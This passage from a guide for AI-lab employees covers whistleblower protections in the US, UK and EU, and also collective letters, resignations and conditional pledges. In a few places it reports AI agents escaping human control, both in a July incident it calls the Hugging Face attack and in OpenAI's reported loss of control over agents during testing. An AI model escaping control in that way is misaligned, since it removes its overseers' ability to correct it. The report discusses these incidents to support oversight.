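| EU Whistleblower Directive | Workers, contractors, former staff, applicants and people who help them | Breaches of the AI Act | Internal channels, national authorities, EU bodies | Set by each country's law |
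| UK, Public Interest Disclosure Act | Employees and most other workers | Lawbreaking, danger to health or safety, cover-ups | Employer, lawyer, listed authorities, others on stricter conditions | Compensation without a cap |

#### California

SB 53, California's disclosure law for frontier developers, created two levels of whistleblower protection, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. Any employee is protected when reporting a breach of the law, including SB 53 itself. Only "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, are protected when reporting a catastrophic danger that breaks no law. The term's exact scope is unclear. It could include everyone who works on information security or, on a narrow reading, only part of the safety team.

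Contractors have no protection unless they can persuade a court that they are really employees. This is a large gap, because AI companies often hire contractors to attack their models to find weaknesses. Lawmakers weakened the bill late in its passage, and it now leaves out many job roles, according to the San Francisco Public Press.

Large developers must run an anonymous internal channel for reports. They must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and quarterly updates to the board, so managers can't easily bury a complaint. Employees can use the channel if they act in good faith, but they are protected from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause to believe what they report. Someone who honestly reports a hunch could therefore have no claim if the company identified and fired them.

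Employers also have to tell staff about these rights and can't enforce contracts that prevent protected reports, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). California's maximum penalty for retaliation is $10,000, about ten minutes' revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. The Institute for Law & AI thinks a lawsuit by the employee is a stronger deterrent.

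#### New York

It is doubtful that the RAISE Act protects employees. The bill legislators considered in May 2025 did, according to Whistleblower Network News' *New York's Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* (2025). AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* also lists such protections in the amended act, but a wiki isn't reliable enough for an employee to risk a job on.

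New York's general whistleblower law gives employees better protection. It covers anyone who reasonably believes that their employer's conduct poses a "substantial and specific" danger to public health or safety, even if the conduct breaks no law, according to Nixon Peabody's *New York expands protections for whistleblowers* (2021). Employees must usually try to alert the employer before going to a public body, but there are exceptions, such as when the danger is imminent.

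#### Federal securities and trade-secret law

Securities law covers an AI danger only if the company misled investors about it. An investor might reasonably want to know that a developer hid a dangerous test result, particularly if the company was selling shares at the time. Dodd-Frank protects only employees who wrote to the SEC before their employer retaliated, because the Supreme Court decided in 2018 that telling a manager isn't enough. Sarbanes-Oxley protects internal reports too. It covers staff at Google and Meta, and has covered Anthropic's since the company listed its shares in November 2026. OpenAI is still private, so its employees generally have to rely on Dodd-Frank.

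An SEC rule also bars anyone, including private companies, from using confidentiality agreements to stop people from reporting possible securities violations to the SEC. The SEC's reward programme for fraud informants, described earlier, pays out only if the penalties exceed $1 million.

Section 1833(b) of title 18 of the US Code protects people from trade-secret claims if they reveal a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. They may also include the secret in a court filing made under seal. The immunity doesn't excuse breaking into files, and it doesn't clearly cover reports about dangers that break no law or reports to foreign governments.

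#### The European Union

The EU's Whistleblower Directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects a wide range of people, including relatives and colleagues who might suffer for the whistleblower's report. In a dispute, the employer has to prove that it harmed the employee for reasons other than the report.

The AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People can use it anonymously, in any official EU language, and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. Employees in California or London can use it too, but the protection against dismissal comes from the national laws of EU countries and may not cover them.

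#### The United Kingdom

The Public Interest Disclosure Act protects workers who reasonably believe that their report is in the public interest and shows one of several kinds of failure, including a danger to somebody's health or safety, whether or not it is illegal. However, the danger must be actual or "likely", which a British appeal tribunal has read as more probable than not. An engineer who thinks there is a 5 per cent chance of disaster would have trouble meeting that test.

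The easiest route is to tell the employer. An employee may also go to a "prescribed person", an authority on an official list, if they reasonably believe the information is substantially true and falls within that authority's remit. The list includes the Health and Safety Executive and members of the House of Commons. The AI Security Institute was not on it in 2025, so an employee should check the current list before writing to the institute. Disclosures to anyone else, including journalists, must meet stricter conditions. Any contract term that forbids a protected disclosure is void. ControlAI's draft ban would add a separate whistleblowing scheme, but that scheme contains the faulty immunity clause already described.

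#### The federal bill

Congress has not passed a whistleblower law for AI. Republican Chuck Grassley and Democrat Chris Coons introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and Legisletter's *S. 1792* still listed it in committee in June 2026. The bill would cover current and former staff who report violations or failures to respond to substantial dangers, according to the Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). Staff could report to Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss. If the company retaliated, they could win their jobs back with double back pay, according to *S. 1792*.

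Twenty-two whistleblower and AI groups support the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. It has a better chance of passing as part of the annual defence bill. In June 2026 Grassley and Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the defence bill and extended it to cover contractors, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. If Congress doesn't adopt that text, the proposal will lapse in January with the other unpassed bills.

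### Danger that breaks no law

Most American whistleblower laws are written for reports of illegal conduct. But Congress has made very little AI development illegal, so employees may foresee a disaster even if their lab is breaking no law. Using the Hugging Face attack as an example, Sayidali and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether the law would have protected an OpenAI employee who had spotted the risk earlier and told the government.

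SB 53 was meant to help in such cases, but its definition of catastrophic risk is narrow. A single incident must risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The danger must also come from one of three causes: expert help with weapons of mass destruction, a serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or escape from human control. The Institute for Law & AI points out that a foreseeable 49 deaths wouldn't count. Neither would a cyberattack of any size that a person ordered the model to carry out.

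An employee who had predicted exactly what happened in July would have failed this test because, although the agents escaped control, nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small. To be protected, the employee would have had to argue that the same weakness could foreseeably lead to something much worse. That argument is reasonable, but few people would want to risk their careers on it.

SB 53 also leaves much of the burden of reporting on employees. Beyond their incident reports and risk summaries, companies have no general duty to report a substantial danger an employee has noticed. In *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, Ganz and Koch describe reporting such a danger as a moral responsibility that falls on employees. Koch leads the AI Whistleblower Initiative and has an interest in stronger laws, but the text of SB 53 supports him on this point.

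Employees can often get around the gap by looking for a false statement by the lab. Even if a weak test environment is legal, telling the public that it is secure may be illegal. SB 53 bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and any employee in California, whatever their job, may report one.

If every worry about a new model were a protected disclosure, companies could find it hard to keep secrets or to dismiss an underperforming employee who had once filed a complaint. The federal bill limits this problem by requiring that the danger be "substantial and specific", a standard that federal whistleblower law has applied to government employees for decades.

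### One missing test result in two cities

Suppose a large developer finds that its new model gives expert help with making a biological weapon, then releases the model with a transparency report that omits the result. Two engineers worked on the test, one in San Francisco and the other in London for the company's British subsidiary.

The San Francisco engineer can report a breach of law without estimating how many people the model might kill. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires the report to summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. Before reporting a breach, the engineer should rule out innocent explanations. A company may withhold details for reasons such as public safety, as long as it describes and justifies what it removed. The law also excuses a misleading statement that was reasonable and made in good faith.

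If neither explanation fits, the engineer can use the internal channel or report directly to the attorney general. The state's general law protects anyone who reports lawbreaking to a government agency, whether or not they are a "covered employee". The trade-secret immunity should also apply, because the engineer suspects a violation and is telling a state official in confidence. Also reporting to the SEC makes sense if the company was raising money while it hid the result.

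Suppose the company then moves the engineer to a dead-end project. In court, the engineer must show that the report contributed to this decision. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have moved the engineer even without the report.

Britain, where the London engineer works, doesn't require such a report, but the British act applies to breaches of foreign law. Leaving the result out can therefore count as a failure to comply with a legal obligation under Californian law. Help with a biological weapon may also endanger health.

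The London engineer should first tell the employer and keep proof of it. If the company does nothing, the engineer can go to a prescribed person such as an MP. The worst mistake would be to copy the colleague and write to California at once, because California's attorney general is not on the British list of authorities and a report there has to meet the stricter conditions. Telling the employer first helps to meet those conditions, whether the engineer later writes to California or to the EU's AI Office, but a tribunal would still ask whether it was reasonable to go to that recipient.

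If the company dismisses the London engineer, the engineer has seven days from the dismissal to apply for interim relief. The engineer needs no minimum period of service to bring the claim. The traditional limit for an ordinary tribunal claim is three months less a day. A 2025 law extends it to six months, but it is safer to work to the shorter limit until a lawyer confirms that the longer one applies.

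Reporting directly to the AI Office would make sense for either engineer if the company also sold the model in Europe. But it would be riskier for the San Francisco engineer than reporting to California, because the American trade-secret immunity mentions only federal, state and local officials.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise never to criticise the company. The law offered him little help, according to Sayidali and colleagues. But after news coverage, OpenAI let him keep the equity and told other former staff that it wouldn't enforce such agreements against them.

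That July, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements had required staff to waive their right to whistleblower awards and to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. OpenAI said its policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms. The SEC had announced no penalty over the complaint by the end of 2025. The press therefore did more than any regulator to change these agreements, although the SEC's rule gave the whistleblowers a legal argument that didn't depend on whether AI was dangerous.

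### Cases from 2025 and 2026

In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell which account is right. Sayidali and colleagues see that as the problem, because other staff may conclude that they couldn't prove retaliation either.

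A former xAI engineer made a similar allegation in a lawsuit, claiming that Elon Musk's company fired him for raising concerns about the safety of its Grok chatbot, according to iTech Post's *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Allegedly Being Fired* (2026). A lawsuit gives only one side, though it can lead a court to order the company to hand over documents.

The best-known case began on 1 October 2026, when OpenAI confirmed it had fired three researchers. It said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". All three had been posting about AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* (2026). One of them, Tomek Korbak, had written in September that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and "very happy" that he was allowed to say so.

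According to a letter to OpenAI from 20 House Democrats, the company checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company.

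The three safety researchers fired by OpenAI give their accounts in Koch (2026), *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*. Korbak says talking to outside evaluators was part of his job because he was a point of contact for one of them. Jasmine Wang says she opened an executive's email by accident, because of an IT error, and reported it within minutes. Mikita Balesni says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. When the three published a letter to OpenAI's leaders, the company replied that a thorough investigation had found breaches of clear policies, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*.

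OpenAI has not published its evidence, so the facts are still in dispute. The legal position is a little clearer, because California's whistleblower laws don't protect reports to a private safety group, which is neither a government agency nor a manager. If the researchers did share secrets with an evaluator, they would have to show that their jobs allowed it. Disappearing messages would make that harder, because the best proof of what the researchers did and didn't say may have been deleted.

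OpenAI's staff had also warned the company through its own channels, with little success. Some raised concerns about its security practices before ChatGPT launched in 2022, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026). The Democrats' letter adds that two employees told executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time.

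### Company policies

Some companies' published policies address AI danger more specifically than others. The comparison below uses documents the companies published in 2024 and 2025, so employees should read their own company's current policy.

| Company | Public policy | What staff can do under it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A separate policy on raising concerns, published in October 2024 | Use an anonymous hotline or go to a government agency |
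| Anthropic | A process within its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for dangerous models | Report breaches of that policy anonymously to a designated officer |
| Google and Meta | General codes of conduct | Use company-wide channels for misconduct of any kind |
| xAI | A short passage in its risk management framework | Take imminent threats to public safety to government agencies |

Anthropic has also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements in ways that would discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. Its reporting process covers breaches of a policy that Anthropic wrote and can change. In February 2026 the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, so employees can no longer report breaches of those commitments.

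OpenAI's policy was the most complete of these in 2025, but the company still faced the dispute over the three researchers a year later. Before relying on any such policy, an employee should find out who reads the reports, whether a complaint about the chief executive goes to somebody else, and whether the policy allows contact with outside evaluators. Contact with evaluators matters more now that the White House accord's signatories have promised to work with them. A written list of what staff may tell evaluators would protect both sides.

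### What one report can bring about

Authorities can demand documents that an employee must not take. California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack and sued it in November 2026. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also accuses the company of answering the subpoenas with little more than public material. An employee who can tell investigators which document to request makes it much harder for a company to respond that way.

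The attorney general brought the case under the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. This partly addresses the Institute for Law & AI's concern that the office has no clear mandate to act on a danger when no law has been broken. The court has not yet decided whether those older laws cover an AI company's internal tests.

A report can also lead the company to correct a false statement, often the quickest result, and give lawmakers evidence. The 20 Democrats asked OpenAI why its answer to a previous letter had left out the two employees' earlier warnings. They also asked the company to keep its pause on its most capable models until independent oversight was in place. Their letter doesn't bind OpenAI, but from January their party's committee chairs can issue subpoenas.

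California's Office of Emergency Services receives the incident reports but has no clear authority to make a company change its behaviour. Whistleblowers may also never learn what happened to their reports, because SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from the state's public records law. The exemption protects their identity but also keeps the warning from the public. The attorney general may pass such reports to the legislature, and from 2027 must publish an anonymised yearly summary of them.

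## Lab employees: speaking in public, acting together and leaving

Many employees who fear superintelligence have nothing to report to a regulator, because their company has openly stated the plan that frightens them. They can still criticise the plan in public, sign letters, refuse work or resign. Whistleblower laws rarely cover these actions, so employees have to rely on other laws and on colleagues who join them.

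### Endorsing the ban bill

Several current employees of AI companies endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill when its sponsors introduced it on 23 September 2026. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) quotes two of them. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems group, thought superintelligence might turn out very well or very badly and objected to "playing such games". Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the present course and said a ban would be "a positive change for the foreseeable future".

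Scholz added that he was not speaking for his employer. The article includes no such disclaimer from Cerón Uribe, though nothing in it suggests that OpenAI supports the bill. Employees who endorse a bill should state that they speak only for themselves, write on their own time and equipment, and use only public information. They should also expect headlines to mention their employer and omit the disclaimer.

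These endorsements help a sponsor because the signers could lose their jobs under a ban, so nobody can easily accuse them of wanting it for money. But a software engineer at DeepMind doesn't necessarily have evidence about extinction that outsiders lack.

### Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's reply

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the main stage of building a model, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His seven posts had 169 million views within five days, about 28 times as many as Jan Leike's announcement of his resignation from OpenAI in 2024, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026).

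Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend), replied that Coxon was correct. He wrote that AI could kill all humans, adding, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". He thought Anthropic was making an honest effort but did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Maxwell (2026) reproduces the post in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*. Her summary gives the probability as 10% rather than more than 10%, and adds the condition "without proper safeguards", which is not in the post. She also reports that Hubinger considers the risk from existing models low.

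The headline of *Scoop*, an Axios interview with Coxon (Mills, 2026), calls him a whistleblower. But Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, only that he feared it would have to cut corners later. Hubinger didn't report wrongdoing either, but gave an opinion and admitted that a plan was missing. An employee who takes the word "whistleblower" literally could wrongly expect legal protection for statements like these.

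Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #81* that public attention to AI risk surged in the following days, though the chief executives' calls for a slowdown added to it. IBTimes UK's *Burnham Urged To Back Kill Switch for Superintelligent AI* (2026) links the letter from more than 70 British lawmakers to Hubinger's estimate. ControlAI had been lobbying those lawmakers for well over a year, so the posts may have helped more with the letter's timing than with winning support for it. They can't explain the American ban bill, which Sanders and Casar had announced five days earlier.

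Dario Amodei responded, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", and then published his plan to slow down without stopping. paddo concludes that the two men agreed on the facts but disagreed about whether someone who accepts them should keep building.

Other people who left had more specific demands. David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned that autumn and argued in *The Atlantic* that companies should run AI labs like nuclear plants (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). This proposal is more useful to legislators than a general warning because they can copy the licensing, inspection and accident-reporting rules for nuclear plants.

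### Joint letters since Project Maven

In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract expire and promised not to build AI for weapons. The protest changed Google's conduct for several years, but the Pentagon hired other companies to do the work, and Google dropped its promise in February 2025. Google has also become less tolerant of protest, firing about 50 employees in 2024 after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government.

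Employees at different companies have since tried to stop governments from playing the companies off against each other. After the Pentagon penalised Anthropic for refusing to let its AI be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, hundreds of Google and OpenAI staff signed a letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided". Their employers were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

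The "Right to Warn" letter of June 2024 had 13 signers, current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Six stayed anonymous, The Hill reported. The signers asked companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism about risk, to set up anonymous reporting channels and not to punish people who warn the public after those channels fail. OpenAI had begun releasing former staff from their non-disparagement agreements a few weeks earlier, so the letter did not cause that. OpenAI's policy on raising concerns followed in October, and SB 53 and the federal whistleblower bill later adopted the idea that staff should be able to report dangers that break no law. The letter probably helped, because its demands were precise enough to turn into legal clauses.

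"Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, was far larger. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, gives its text and counts 1,224 signers a day later. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They wanted to make a later slowdown possible, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. One OpenAI signer wrote that an indefinite ban might become necessary, while another opposed stopping at all. Campaigners therefore can't count the 1,224 as supporters of a ban.

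By the first evening, about 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's had signed, based on employee numbers on LinkedIn. That is about 4 per cent of the three labs' combined staff, close to the share of Google's workforce that signed the Maven letter. Google could do what the Maven signers wanted by itself, but only governments can deliver what the 2026 signers asked for, and the White House has rejected a slowdown.

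Signing was fairly safe, because Amodei signed too and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. But 267 of the first 1,134 signers withheld their names, according to akrolsmir's copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained that the wording was too soft. He argued that officials would close a bridge at once if engineers disagreed about whether its chance of collapsing was small or very large. thezvi thinks a blunter letter would have lost many of the senior signers. Both may be right, since outside scientists' statements face the same trade-off between blunt wording and attracting signers.

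### What American law protects

Private employers in the United States can fire most staff for any reason the law does not forbid, and the constitutional right to free speech limits only the government. Employees who speak or act together have some protection, but how much depends heavily on what they are asking for.

| Action by an employee in California | Main protection | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
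| Joint letter about contracts, retaliation or workload | Federal labour law | Leaves out supervisors |
| Public support for a bill | State law on employees' political activity | The employee must show that the company had a rule or policy against it |
| Refusing a task that breaks the law | State whistleblower law | The task must really be illegal |
| Refusing a lawful task while keeping the job | Usually none | The company may fire the employee |
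| Resigning | None needed | Loss of unvested shares; duty of confidence continues |

The National Labor Relations Act protects employees, with or without a union, who act together for "mutual aid or protection". In 1962 the Supreme Court ruled that it protected seven workers who had walked out of a freezing machine shop. In 1978 the court ruled that employees may also take such concerns to legislators and the public, as long as the concerns aren't too remote from their interests as employees.

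A protest about public danger can fall outside the act because it is about other people. In 2004 the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the act, ruled that the act didn't protect two nurses who had called a state hotline about the heat in their nursing home, because they had acted for the patients' sake. An engineer who warns that a model could kill members of the public is in much the same position. In an older case, the Supreme Court let a television station fire technicians who had handed out leaflets attacking its programmes without mentioning their dispute over working conditions.

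On this reading, the Right to Warn signers who were still employed were better protected than those who signed "Pacing the Frontier", because they wanted changes to their own contracts. Employees who worry about retaliation, exhausting release schedules or losing their jobs to AI should say so in the letter. Inventing such a worry would be dishonest and probably fail.

The act also leaves out supervisors, probably including Hubinger, who heads a team, and it doesn't usually cover people who act alone. Employees have six months to complain to the board, which can order reinstatement and back pay but not punitive damages. In Britain, a strike has legal protection only if a union calls it after a ballot and the dispute is mainly about working conditions.

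Shares put more pressure on employees than the law does. Companies release them in stages, a process called vesting, and employees who leave early lose the rest. Anthropic's staff get none in their first six months, so Coxon gave up all his Anthropic shares by leaving after four. He told Mills that he no longer stood to gain from Anthropic's valuation, though he still owns shares in OpenAI. Someone with a $2 million grant that vests evenly over four years would lose $1.25 million by leaving after 18 months. Non-disparagement terms, where companies still use them, can put even vested shares at risk.

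### Pressing for commitments and declining projects

Employees can ask their company to promise in advance when it will stop development. Meta pledged in 2025 to "stop development", and OpenAI pledged to "halt further development", if their systems became too dangerous to operate safely, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office. Anthropic made a similar pledge in 2023, but The Straits Times' *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026) notes that the company has since removed it.

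A promise is harder to drop if it is in the safety framework that SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow. The company can still change the framework, but it has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Staff could therefore ask for the framework to name a test, the result that would stop training, and a person outside the product team who decides whether the model has reached that result. They could also ask for 60 days' notice before any change, so they have time to object or leave.

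An employee who doesn't want to work on a project should first ask for a transfer, in writing and before the work starts. Managers often agree, because a reluctant researcher is of little use. If a manager refuses, the employee is in a weak position, even if colleagues feel the same way. American labour law protects a full strike over working conditions, but employees who refuse only some of their tasks while drawing full pay usually lose that protection.

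### Staying or leaving

The argument for staying is strongest for people who do safety work. They can find faults before release, argue in meetings that outsiders never hear about and notice when a promise is about to lapse. Some also believe that their company should reach superintelligence first because no rival will act as responsibly, a theory that Fortune (2026) describes. But if employees of several companies believe this at once, all of those companies race.

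Those who favour leaving answer that a person who thinks the work may kill everyone shouldn't help with it, even if someone else would do it instead. They also argue that good researchers make a company more respectable, and that the public learns something from a resignation that it wouldn't from a private objection. Leaving can also free people for other work. Some former employees have founded independent auditors, according to *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (2026), a post on the Chinese blog 不懂经 that summarises *New York* magazine's interviews with eight people who left OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The interviewees had known about the risks when they joined, but had since lost trust in their leaders. Some said that managers listened carefully and promised to change, but didn't.

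Outsiders can't check how much influence employees who stay at a lab have, but the employees can, by listing the decisions they changed in the past year and asking whether a colleague would agree with the list. Writing down in advance what would make them leave also helps, because people get used to small compromises.

Leaving can also intensify the race between labs. PBS reports that Anthropic's founders had quit OpenAI. They wanted to build AI more safely, but they created one of OpenAI's strongest competitors. Leike also took his skills to Anthropic after he resigned.

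### Whether the company simply hires someone else

Suppose a company has 200 researchers who all contribute equally, and one resigns. Hiring a successor takes four months. The successor works at half the leaver's rate for two months and at 90 per cent of it from then on. In the first year the company gets

(4 × 0) + (2 × 0.5) + (6 × 0.9) = 6.4

months of work instead of 12. It loses 5.6 months out of 2,400, or 0.23 per cent, which delays a year's progress by less than a day. If the successor comes from a rival, the rival has a gap to fill too.

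So the company replaces the leaver, but only partly and after a delay. The loss of one researcher's work hardly matters, and nearly all the effect of Coxon's resignation came from what he said about it. If 20 of the 200 left together, the same calculation would give a delay of 17 days. The actual delay would probably be longer, because the company would struggle to hire 20 good people as quickly as one.

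The calculation gives a safety researcher a reason to stay. If one leaves, the 5.6 months are lost from safety work, and the successor may care less about safety. Coxon worked on making models more capable, so the best reason for staying did not apply to him as it does to Hubinger.

### Conditional pledges

Many employees might act if they knew that enough others would. Suppose that, of 100 researchers, 5 would refuse to work on self-improving AI regardless of what others did, 15 would refuse if at least 20 people refused in total, and 30 would refuse if at least 50 did. The other 50 would never refuse. If the first 5 refuse openly, the next group sees only 5 people refusing and keeps working. But if the researchers give a lawyer confidential pledges stating their conditions, the lawyer can see that 50 people (5 + 15 + 30) could refuse together with every condition met.

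In November 2023, OpenAI's employees helped reverse the board's dismissal of Sam Altman by acting together. More than 700 of about 770 threatened to move to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned, and he returned within days. But Microsoft had offered them all jobs, and they were protecting the value of their shares. Employees who refuse to build superintelligence would be giving up money, and no other frontier developer is likely to promise them the same work.

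A pledge needs an exact description of the work it covers, a threshold, a deadline and someone trustworthy to confirm that the signers are employees. The threshold should count only people the project can't do without, because 50 signatures from the sales department wouldn't delay a training run. Courts won't enforce the pledge and some signers will back out, so organisers should set the threshold higher than the number they need. Organisers of a pledge across rival companies also need a lawyer's advice on antitrust law, which is more lenient toward workers' agreements about their own conditions than toward other agreements between competitors' staff.

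### When AI writes the code

Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September 2026. A programmers' strike would have stopped development at a software company ten years ago, but a manager with enough computing power could now keep much of the work going. The number of people whose refusal to work would matter is probably falling.

But the share of code that people write is a poor measure of how much a company needs them. People still decide which experiments to run, judge whether surprising results are real and approve expensive training runs. According to 不懂经, researchers still have to supply the AI with ideas and direction, and Coxon was frightened by the prospect that it would no longer need them to.

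Each person's leverage could even rise for a while. Suppose AI lets the company in the earlier example do the same work with 50 researchers, and AI agents cover half of a leaver's work while the post is empty. Each resignation would lose the company only 3.6 months of work, but out of a total of 600 instead of 2,400, so the delay would grow from less than a day to just over two days. This advantage disappears once AI can also choose the experiments.

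Nobody outside the companies can tell how close they are to automating AI research. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that evidence on the subject depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary" releases from companies. Employees could press for regular figures on how much of the research people still direct. They could also use those figures to judge how long a threat to leave would influence their employers.
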